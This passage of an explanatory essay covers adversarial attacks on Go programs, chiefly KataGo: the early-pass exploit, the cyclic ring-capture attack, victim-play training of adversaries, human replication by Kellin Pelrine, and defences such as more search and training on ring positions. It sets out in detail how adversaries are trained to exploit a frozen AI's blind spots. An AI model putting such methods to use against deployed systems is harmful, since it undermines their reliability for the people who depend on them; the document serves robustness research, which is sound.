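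Even a little search exposes the mistake. Suppose the value head rates the position after KataGo's pass at +0.99 for KataGo. If the search then tries a pass by the adversary, the game is over, so the program scores the position by the rules instead of estimating its value, and gets −1. The average value of passing drops to about zero. A second visit to the same ending lowers it to about −0.34, and almost any other move now looks better. But with very few visits, the search may never try the adversary's pass.

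The results fit this explanation. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 visits. The adversary normally plans as if KataGo did no search. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's search exactly, it won 88 per cent of games at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16, and the attack failed at 32. KataGo used 1,500 visits for its full searches later in its training.

An early version of the paper reported higher win rates, of 80 per cent against 32 visits and up to 54 per cent against 64. Outside checks cast doubt on these figures. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* relayed that KataGo's creator could reproduce the mistake without search, but that even a tiny amount of search made it disappear. The much lower figures in the final version are closer to what KataGo's creator found.

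### Winning with random moves

The pass attack requires little ingenuity. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs by hand, inspired by the adversary's play. The most successful, Edge, plays random legal moves on the outermost ring of the board that still has room. If KataGo passes and a second pass would win the game, Edge passes too.

Edge won 45 per cent of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. The hand-written programs almost never won as Black, because their wins usually came from komi, the 6.5 points added to White's score in these games. Komi probably decided Edge's wins because its random stones enclose almost no territory but touch most of the empty space, so very few empty points count for either side, and both players have placed about the same number of stones. Edge's average margin was negative because it lost many games heavily.

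An earlier KataGo network did even worse. Without search, it lost every game to Edge and to a program that played random moves anywhere on the board. With four or more visits, none of the simple programs did well against either network.

These results are evidence against crediting the pass attack to an inventive optimiser. Random play was enough to find it, whereas Krakovna and colleagues stress that stronger algorithms find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Training added the corner, which lets the attack work with either colour and often win by more than 50 points.

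People had found similar tricks without any training. In the Online Go Server thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a former moderator recalled a cheater who had learned to provoke a bot into passing too early and used the trick from several accounts. The moderator shut down the affected bots, and they were back within days after a fairly simple fix.

### Had KataGo already won?

Many Go players who looked at the published games thought that KataGo had won them. On the Online Go Server, one user reported that the site's automatic scoring handled a sample game correctly under Chinese rules, and others pointed out that all the site's rule sets include a step for removing dead stones. Another complained that the researchers had beaten the rule set or the server, but not KataGo. A Reddit commenter argued that KataGo's pass was correct and that judging it by a scoring method it was not designed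 for proved nothing, but conceded that this argument would be wrong if KataGo had trained under the rules used to judge it.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion went further and said that KataGo deserved congratulations. On this account, KataGo did what its users want by stopping when the game was settled, even though it lost under an artificial count, and the adversary was the one gaming the specification.

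Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was both trained and configured to use. They had switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass more like a human, which some critics assumed had caused the losses. The most relevant of these seems to be "friendly passing". According to KataGo's release notes, it lets KataGo pass in reply to an opponent's pass without first clearing away dead stones, and it applies only under named rule sets other than Tromp–Taylor. In the pass attack KataGo passes first, so this feature would be a poor explanation even if it had been on.

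A more technical objection concerned how the games were scored. The researchers used the same softened rules as KataGo's training, which make an exception for pass-alive territory, but one critic on LessWrong argued that they had scored the games more strictly. The softened rules make no difference in the sample games, because the groups around KataGo's territory are not pass-alive. One of the paper's authors wrote that no area-scoring rules KataGo had ever supported would have given it the win. The critic looked up the definition of pass-alive and withdrew the objection.

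KataGo's behaviour with search also suggests that it was not following human conventions when it passed. If it had been, more search should not have changed its decision, because the pass would have been equally good after 32 visits. Instead, it stopped passing once the search reached the end of the game and applied the scoring code. KataGo also learned without human games, so it cannot have picked up the convention from people. Its early pass matches what a person would do, but this is probably an accident of its training.

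Wang and colleagues are right that KataGo was trained for these rules, but the claim is weaker than it sounds. They note that no other rule set was more common in training, yet this one supplied only a small part of the data. The network receives the rules as input, so it could in principle learn when to capture dead stones and when to leave them. In much of its training, though, leaving them was right. Under territory scoring, a player can lose points by filling in their own territory to capture a dead stone, and the softened rules sometimes make the capture unnecessary. A network that had learned that dead stones can usually stay on the board would play well in almost all of these games but badly against the pass attack.

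Another commenter on LessWrong distinguished the correct scoring rule in KataGo's code from the network's quick judgement, which comes only from the positions it was trained on. The commenter argued that saying KataGo was "trained to be aware" of the rule confuses the two. The commenter also doubted that the mistake was worth fixing, since it hardly ever occurs in practice and search already corrects it. More training on such positions would use up some of the network's capacity and might make KataGo more annoying to play against. According to the same commenter, KataGo's creator was untroubled by the attack for similar reasons.

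Giving more weight to the size of its wins would not have made KataGo capture the stones, although someone else suggested it would. The network's score prediction already included the territory around the scattered stones, so capturing them would not have raised the predicted score. That prediction was wrong under the rules, and a stronger preference for points would not have corrected it.

The critics are therefore right that KataGo would have won with human scoring, but wrong that it was playing a different game from its opponent. Their better argument is practical, since most people who play against KataGo either use rules that remove dead stones or let it search, and the attack fails in both cases.

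### The pass-alive patch

Wang and colleagues wrote a patch to test whether KataGo lost the games because it passed. After each search, the patched program removes the pass from its options unless it has no other legal moves or its only other legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The patch also forbids moves inside that territory, because a program that cannot pass might otherwise fill in the space that keeps its groups alive.

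The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched KataGo, although KataGo's network had not changed. KataGo also won three unpatched games in which it did not pass. Together, these results are strong evidence that the early pass caused KataGo's losses without the patch.

The patch forces the program to play on long after a game is decided, which frustrates human opponents, and it relies on a hand-written procedure for recognising pass-alive territory. It also created a new weakness, because the right move in a seki may be to pass. Wang and colleagues give an example in which KataGo, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version, which is not allowed to pass, plays into the seki, loses its stones, and loses the game by 25.5 points.

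They found this weakness when they trained another adversary against the patched program, starting from an early KataGo network instead of a random one. The new adversary learned to set up these seki positions repeatedly. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original. This is a clear example of what Krakovna and colleagues describe. The patch relies on the assumption that playing on is at least as good as passing while open points remain outside one's own safe territory. That is true in nearly every position, but the adversary learned to create positions where it is false.

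### The rules, the opponent, or both

Changing either the scoring or KataGo's behaviour is enough to reverse the result:

| | KataGo passes early | KataGo plays on |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical count | Adversary wins | KataGo wins |
| Dead stones removed by agreement | KataGo wins | KataGo wins |

The pass attack exploits both the rules and the opponent, because the adversary wins only if the opponent passes early and the score is then counted mechanically.

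As a defender of the specification-gaming view could point out, KataGo's mistake does not by itself rule out a loophole in the rules. Every win in Go needs a mistake by the loser, since a player who starts from a winning position and plays perfectly cannot lose. But the rules explain only why KataGo's mistake lost so many points, not why KataGo made it. Passing with dead stones on the board is harmless when players settle their status by agreement, but it can lose more than 200 points under the mechanical count. Both players faced the same count, and KataGo had plenty of time to protect itself by capturing a few stones.

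The adversary also specialised in beating one network. As it trained, its win rate against an earlier KataGo network without search fell to about 22 per cent, while its win rate against the latest one stayed near 100 per cent. If the attack purely exploited a loophole in the rules, its success should not depend so much on the opponent. In this respect the pass attack is closer to the distant tic-tac-toe move than to Eurisko's fleets.

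Whether the passing trick counts as specification gaming depends on whose intentions matter. It clearly does if the standard is what human players mean by winning at Go, because the adversary wins the count without controlling most of the board. The answer is less clear if the standard is what Wang and colleagues wanted. They had set out to find a specific weakness in KataGo and wrote that they would hesitate to call a generally stronger Go program an attack, so the adversary gave them what they had asked for. But they were not satisfied with it, and developed the patch partly so that later adversaries would not get stuck on the passing trick, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, run by the safety research group FAR AI. In Krakovna and colleagues' terms, Wang and colleagues rewrote the specification after seeing what it had rewarded.

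The rewritten task led to the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a large group outright. KataGo loses those stones under human scoring as well, so the rules as written no longer explain the result.

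## The view that agents exploit their opponents' blind spots

Gleave, Wang and their co-authors attribute KataGo's defeats to blind spots, which are kinds of position that KataGo misjudges. In their view, the adversary plays Go badly but wins by steering the game into these positions. Ordinary opponents rarely do this, so a program can have an excellent record and still lose repeatedly to an opponent that does.

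On this view, KataGo loses because it makes a specific, repeatable mistake that much weaker players would avoid, and the winner has learned little apart from how to bring that mistake about. A mistake alone would not set these losses apart, because every loss in Go involves one.

### Robots that win by lying down

The idea comes from experiments with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against two-legged robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker won 47 per cent of its games, while the new one won 86 per cent, although it never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the two robots touching.

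To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value, and changed nothing else. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent, but the blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the new blocker. The new blocker was therefore doing almost nothing to stop a runner physically, and won by influencing what the runner observed.

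A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1 per cent of games, so not every unfamiliar opponent confused the runner. In a penalty shoot-out, by contrast, random and limp goalkeepers won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of games, so part of the weakness there was due to unfamiliarity. In sumo wrestling, where a robot loses as soon as it falls, the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but kneeling worked less well against the other two.

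The new opponents trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as their victims. This is good evidence that self-play can leave weaknesses that take little training to exploit, but the victims were not exceptionally skilled, and a small error in a joint can topple a walking robot. Go is a harder test because a single slightly inferior move rarely loses a game, and KataGo plays better than any human.

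### Victim-play, step by step

Both sets of experiments freeze the victim. Once a player's policy, its rule for choosing actions, stops changing, that player becomes part of the other player's environment. Let $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ give the next state after the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$ in state $s$. With a frozen victim, the adversary faces

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

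where $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's fixed policy, from which its action is a random draw. What remains is an ordinary learning problem for one player. Training rewards whatever beats this victim, and it never penalises a move that some other opponent would have punished.

Wang and colleagues combined this idea with AlphaZero's method. Their adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. It learned only from positions where it was the one to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

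The search also had to change. In self-play, a program's search can choose the opponent's replies the same way it chooses the program's own moves, because the opponent is a copy. In victim-play the opponent is a different agent, so the adversary's search uses the usual formula only for the adversary's moves. For the victim's moves, it samples from the probabilities given by the victim's own policy head.

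An invented example shows how this favours traps. Suppose a move loses if the opponent finds one particular reply and wins otherwise. The victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 0.1. A search that assumes a careful opponent soon concentrates on the refutation and values the move near −1. The adversary's search values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, far above a sound move in an even position. The adversary's model of the victim leaves out the victim's own search, which would have taken far too much compute to simulate at every step.

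Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights, because copying KataGo's weights would have required access that the attacker did not have, and because a random start encourages exploration. But a random player loses every game against KataGo, so the network cannot learn how to win from a win signal that is always −1. KataGo's auxiliary targets helped, since a network can learn who ends up owning which points even from a lost game. They also trained the adversary against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims.

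The adversary that found the cyclic attack trained on a curriculum of 28 stages, all with the patch that stops KataGo from passing early. The first victim was an early KataGo network, no bigger than the adversary's own, that played without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger network. After eleven networks it had reached the latest one. The victim's search then grew from 2 visits to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games at each stage.

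At DeepMind, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed a very similar method in order to measure how far a policy is from perfect play. Their starting point is a policy's exploitability:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

Here $v^*$ is the average result that perfect play guarantees, $b(\pi)$ is the best response, meaning the opponent that does best against the policy $\pi$, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is the average result of $\pi$ against that opponent. A policy with an exploitability of zero has no weakness that an opponent can exploit. Nobody can calculate the best response in a game the size of Go, so Timbers and colleagues train an approximate one, using a search that samples the frozen policy's moves. If the approximate response wins, its results give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

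They point out that exploitability is a crude measure for a game like chess. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the weakness.

In Go, the method of Timbers and colleagues beat a replica of AlphaZero by exploiting how the game is scored at the end, much as the pass attack does. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the work reports win rates of 90 per cent against the replica when it used no search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. In chess, the method beat an early version of the program but failed against later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it failed because the exploiter never won a game it could learn from. A curriculum addresses this problem, so the failure is weak evidence that the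 later versions had nothing to exploit.

### Capturing a ring

An expert Go player on Wang's team annotated a typical game of the cyclic attack. The adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. White's opening moves were poor, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. A strong human would have judged Black's position just as favourable.

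At move 20 White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by any normal judgement. Elsewhere White played low, mostly on the second and third lines, which left the centre to Black. The annotator suspects that this helped later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

From move 74, White used its dead stones as the core of an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or more, White led Black into joining the stones around them into a ring, then closed in on the ring from outside. Black's last chance came at move 189, when straightforward moves would have saved the group and won the game by a huge margin. The annotator thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found them, but KataGo, playing Black, moved elsewhere. Black could not recover in the remaining 109 moves.

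This simplified position shows what the players can win or lose in such a ring. The diagram covers part of a larger board, with X for Black and O for White. White's outer stones are safe, and White also holds the points just beyond the diagram's edges.

```
     b  c  d  e  f  g  h
  9  O  O  O  O  O  O  O
  8  O  X  X  X  X  X  O
  7  .  X  O  O  O  X  O
  6  O  X  O  .  O  X  O
  5  O  X  O  O  .  X  O
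  4  O  X  X  X  X  X  .
  3  O  O  O  O  O  O  O
```

Black's ring has three liberties, at b7, f5 and h4. The white group inside has two, at e6 and f5. If it is Black's turn, Black plays f5, White can fill only one of the ring's two remaining liberties, and Black captures the seven white stones by playing e6. The ring then lives in the space they leave. If it is White's turn, White plays h4 and captures the ring before Black can make the two moves it needs, so Black has to see the danger before White plays h4.

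KataGo's creator, David Wu, hypothesises that the program misjudges the ring because it counts the same liberties more than once. Information about liberties passes through the network from stone to neighbouring stone. In a ring, it returns to where it started, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. It could then count three liberties as six or nine and evaluate the ring as safe. KataGo's input already marks chains that are short of liberties, so a miscount is unlikely for a ring as small as the one above. Miscounts would be more likely for larger rings made of several chains, which are typical of real games. Nobody has confirmed the mechanism in detail, but Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring can change KataGo's evaluation dramatically, even when it has almost no effect on the real state of the game.

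The estimates from KataGo's value head are consistent with a blind spot. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapses, often a single move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with more than 128 visits is stronger than any human. FAR AI also published ten sample games against the patched version with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it has little territory left if the trap fails.

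The adversary's losses also show how narrow its ability is. In all ten lost games that the expert examined, it had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let the stones escape. Sometimes this was because its search modeled KataGo as a player without search, which would not notice the danger, so it did not prioritize the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement before the adversary had a clear chance to capture, often with moves that KataGo might have played anyway to finish a won game.

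Board size provides another check. The adversary had trained on boards from 7 to 19 lines wide. It built rings only on boards at least 12 lines wide, and it won only on those boards.

Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues tracked this figure to rule out the possibility that the adversary was simply a better-trained Go program, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The adversary's training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, more than four times the 513 days the original KataGo needed to surpass the strongest open programs of its time. That much computation could have produced a very strong player. However, most of it went to the victim's long searches in the later stages, and the adversary played fewer than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo had. The amount of computation alone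 still cannot settle whether the adversary learned to play Go well, but its games against other opponents can.

### From scattered captures to rings

The adversary began using rings only later in its training. The expert on Wang's team sampled games from about ten points in that training, against four versions of the patched KataGo, to trace how the strategy changed. In every win, the adversary made one decisive capture that KataGo had misjudged, and KataGo never lost simply by playing too cautiously.

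Early in training, the captures followed no pattern a person could describe. They worked mainly against the earliest KataGo network, which, without search, judged liberties poorly in many kinds of position.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had developed a recognisable method. It let KataGo build one enormous group with few liberties and surrounded it with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo could have captured many of these stones and relieved the group, but it left them. It often lost the group after filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected. In one of these games, KataGo, playing Black without search, could have secured its main group by giving up some stones at the bottom of the board. It tried to keep everything and missed further chances to escape during a few exchanges on the left, and White then captured the entire right side.

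Some of these large groups were rings, but most were not. KataGo also misjudged large non-ring groups when they were short of liberties, so the weakness extends beyond the rings in Wu's hypothesis. But this method won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly built rings. At first these also failed against a searching opponent, which the expert explains by the traps being too short. If KataGo's fatal mistake comes only one or two moves before the capture, searching ahead will reveal the capture in time to avoid the mistake. The successful attacks against 4,096 visits had at least three moves between the last chance to escape and the capture. Towards 500 million steps the adversary began to set these longer traps, and its win rate against the searching KataGo rose steeply.

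In the middle of training, the adversary got worse against the earliest and weakest network as it got better at beating strong ones, which strongly supports the blind-spot view. The weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to rescue the big group. The expert does not think it understood the danger better than the stronger networks did. Those networks had learned not to waste moves when far ahead, a habit that is correct against normal opponents but left them open to the attack.

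### Who beats whom

The cyclic adversary lost to Tony Wang, the lead author and a novice at Go, by 65.5 points when he played White and by 36.5 when he played Black, which suggests that it had not become good at Go. *Human games*, a page on FAR AI's project website, also records his two games against the earlier adversary that relied on the pass attack, which he won by more than 250 points each. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public in a month and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks count down from around 30 for beginners to 1 for strong club players, so 17 kyu is a novice's rank.

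These games were a slightly unfair test because the adversary's search wrongly assumed that its human opponents would move like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, given how badly the adversary did even against KataGo networks it had not trained against.

The adversary also played two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a 17-kyu player should almost never beat a program that defeats professionals. The adversary won these games even though its search was still predicting KataGo's moves and so repeatedly mispredicted its opponent.

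Human players have exploited the weakness in programs other than KataGo far more reliably than the adversary has. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help. He placed a group for the program to surround, then encircled the resulting ring of stones and made its capture certain before the program reacted. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero running at 4,096 visits. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available there at the time. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

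Pelrine then gave the same bot a handicap of nine stones, so it had nine stones on the board before his first move. With that advantage, a professional would almost always beat any opponent, human or machine. By move 141 Pelrine had surrounded the bot's ring, though his encirclement had so many defects that the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned after move 227. Other players have since beaten KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

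Pelrine's wins as a human player answer two objections to the machine results. He could not query the victim's network as the adversary did, so the attack does not depend on that access. He also did not need to memorise exact moves, so the weakness is a general misjudgement rather than a response to one arrangement of stones. Still, Pelrine is a strong player who planned each trap over a hundred moves or more, and it would be odd to deny his skill. A defender of the discovery view could add that he learned something true and useful from a machine, but it is mainly about programs. The strategy fails against a competent person, because the person defends the ring.

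Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, describes the weakness in similar terms. He said in a livestream that anyone who plays like a fool can now beat the best programs. The Chinese outlet Sanyan Caijing reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026). He said people had first set a very weak program against a strong one, then found that humans could do the same. The human plays chaotically, the program follows along, and it can lose even with a nine-stone advantage. He called this a less refined way to win that relies on a bug rather than real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time.

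The last claim is a guess, since nobody tried the attack on the version of AlphaGo he faced, though the results with other programs make it plausible. The rest of his account agrees with the experiments. Like Wang and colleagues, he distinguishes beating the program from playing better Go.

Shin Jin-seo, who beat KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, seems at first to contradict him. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he said that nobody could win an even game against such a program, even if all humanity made it a goal. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that he told reporters before the match that players could lure programs of AlphaGo's era into mistakes but had to meet today's programs with skill. KataGo's developers have trained it against the cyclic attack since late 2022, so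 the program he faced was not the one that Pelrine exploited. Shin was probably also talking about winning by sound play, which is compatible with the other champion's statement if that champion meant winning by any moves at all.

### Why self-play leaves holes

A game is transitive if one can rank the players so that everyone beats those below them. The results above do not fit any ranking, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single number can therefore describe the adversary's strength. On the Elo scale, its 97.3 per cent win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its results on KGS imply the rating of a novice.

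Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game with this property, and it shows how training against only the latest version of oneself can go wrong. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the current player always plays rock, the best reply is paper. If training finds the best reply each time, the next player will always play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time, so training appears to be making progress, but every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

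A better procedure is for each new version to reply to the average of all earlier versions. Suppose the first version plays rock, and each later version plays the best reply to the whole record. If two options tie, it picks the one the last version did not play. The gain in the last column is the exploitability of a player who chooses at random in the recorded proportions.

| Versions so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Best reply | Its average gain |
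|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 10 | 4, 3, 3 | Paper | 1/10 |
| 100 | 34, 33, 33 | Paper | 1/100 |

After two versions, for example, the record is half rock and half paper. Paper is the best reply, averaging 1/2 because it beats rock and ties with paper. Scissors wins and loses equally often, and rock does worse still. As the record grows, it approaches one third of each move, a mix that no reply can beat. When both players use this mix, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

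Results of this kind give self-play its reputation for robustness. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where a player has no blind spots to exploit. But the calculation above relied on finding the best reply at every step, which is trivial with three options and impossible in Go. A real program finds only the replies that its search and its small amount of random exploration turn up. Playing against old versions does not remove the problem either. The robots in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues still fell over, even though they had trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents.

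In self-play, the two sides also share their errors. If a network rates rings as safe, so does the copy it plays against, which is therefore unlikely to spend a hundred moves attacking one. The ring survives, the game result seems to confirm the rating, and the value head is not corrected. Rings are also rare in normal play, so few games would correct the error by accident. An adversary with its own network and a record of what the victim actually does does not share the error.

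Gleave and colleagues give a related explanation. Self-play changes a network in small steps, so the network may settle on a strategy that no small change would improve, even though a completely different strategy would win. Their adversaries start from random weights, probably far from anything the victim met in training. Timbers and colleagues suggest forgetting also plays a part. Their AlphaZero replica lost in a kind of final position that they think it saw only at the very start of training, when both sides played almost at random, and later forgot how to judge.

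These explanations conflict with the common expectation that play becomes more transitive, with fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, as players get stronger. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games such as Go have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards its upper tip, so the strongest strategies should form few cycles. The paper proves that a wide class of games has this structure and reports finding it in nine tested games.

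Records of human games support the view that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common among strategies of middling strength and rarer towards both ends. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds this pattern by counting the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy in games from two online chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

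Wang and colleagues present their result as a conflict with this picture, since KataGo is about as strong as any Go player has ever been. The conflict is partly a matter of definitions, because the width of the spinning top describes cycles among strategies of similar strength, and the adversary is not similar to KataGo in strength except when the two play each other. A cycle that runs from the top of the ranking to the bottom and back can exist even if strong players are almost perfectly ordered among themselves. Game records would seldom contain such a cycle, because people on chess servers play many opponents and do not spend a million games learning to beat one that never changes. If Czarnecki and colleagues are right, other strong programs that play normally are unlikely to exploit a strong program's blind spots, but a weak player trained only to beat it still might.

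## Do more search, more training or a different network remove the weakness?

Since 2022, researchers and KataGo's developers have tried to stop it falling for the ring trap by making it look further ahead, training it on more games and using better networks. These are the things that made KataGo good at Go, so they should also cure the weakness if it falls for the trap because it isn't yet good enough. Each remedy helped to some extent, but after each one somebody still found a way to capture a ring.

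### Ten million visits per move

Wang and colleagues gave KataGo longer and longer searches, while the adversary kept to 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent and from 58 to 84 per cent. Increasing the search from one million to ten million visits may therefore have made little difference, but the fall from 97 per cent is real. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo judges the decisive positions more accurately when it searches more.

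That much search is impractical, though. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, and are about a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used in its matches against professionals. At that setting KataGo examines over 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary and still loses most games. The adversary gains nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, so it isn't winning by reading further ahead. Pelrine, playing without computer help, also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

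Search helps so little because it relies on the network it is supposed to correct. If a program considered ten moves at every turn, ten million visits would cover only about seven turns. KataGo searches much deeper along a few lines, but its policy head selects those lines and its value head evaluates the positions they end in. If the value head rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, the search detects the danger only on lines that come close to the capture.

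Some decline is expected, since any program plays better with more search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest comparing it with how quickly a program pulls ahead of a copy of itself when only the original gets more search. The KataGo programs they tested needed more search to pull ahead of the strongest ring adversaries than to pull ahead of their own copies, even though those adversaries lose to amateurs.

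### Starting games inside the trap

Training on the failure worked much better, at least at first. In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its self-play so that 0.08 per cent of games began from hand-written positions in which a ring was already under attack, so the results could correct the value head's mistake. The other games preserve KataGo's normal strength. As online players found more kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

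By May 2023, a small change to KataGo's training games had made the original adversary nearly harmless, which ten million visits of search had failed to do. The adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with just 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for the equivalent of another 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent over 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games against KataGo with 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

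The repair had nevertheless changed how the network processes rings. Wang and colleagues compared its activations on pairs of positions that differed only by a small change that broke the ring in one of them. The activations stayed similar through the early layers and diverged sharply at layer 26, in a few channels (the separate grids of numbers that make up a layer). Training on ring positions altered those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that KataGo had learned something about rings in general, but too little to cover the variations a determined opponent could find.

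To compare the cost of such attacks, Tseng and colleagues define how much training a program can withstand. For a program $\pi$ with a fixed amount of search, let $C(\alpha)$ be the computation used to train an adversary $\alpha$ that searches no more than $\pi$ does. Then

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\alpha}\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ wins at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of its games against } \pi\,\}$$

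Nobody can try every adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to train an adversary that reaches a given win rate against $\pi$. For a win rate of 50 per cent, this bound is at most the compute used to train $\pi$, because an equally strong agent would win half its games against $\pi$. An attack is informative when it uses far less compute than that.

### A gift of two stones

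Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. One adversary, descended from the earlier ones, won 65 per cent of its games by capturing rings when the network used 4,096 visits. Another found a different mistake. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on capturing rings, which left it freer to explore.

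This invented position shows the idea. X is Black (the adversary), O is White (KataGo), and it is White's turn to play. White's outer stones are safe.

```
  5  O  O  O  .
  4  X  X  O  .
  3  .  X  O  .
  2  X  X  O  .
  1  .  O  .  O
     a  b  c  d
```

Black's group has one eye, at a3, and is dead. White can safely ignore it, or connect at c1 to remove any doubt. If White instead plays a1, threatening to capture the group by playing a3, White's two stones at a1 and b1 share a single liberty, and Black can capture both by playing c1.

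Black's new stone has only one liberty, at b1, so White would normally recapture it. But the superko rule forbids this, because it would leave a white stone at b1 and nothing at a1 or c1, which is exactly the board before White's sacrifice. White has to play elsewhere. Unless that move makes a threat Black must answer, Black then plays b1, which makes a second eye at a1 and brings the dead group back to life.

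Under the variant of superko that also takes account of whose turn it is, White could recapture at once, because the repeated position would have Black to move instead of White. Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because White would gain nothing even then, and because KataGo trained with superko and receives a list of the moves the rule currently forbids. The list may not help, since the recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the two stones and so isn't on the list when KataGo decides whether to offer them.

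The gift adversary won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, after about 6 per cent as much training as its victim. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at around 64 visits. The attack loses effectiveness faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searches more, which makes sense for a mistake that becomes apparent within a few moves. The adversary had specialised in steering this particular network into the trap, but KataGo's developer found that earlier networks also misjudged the resulting positions.

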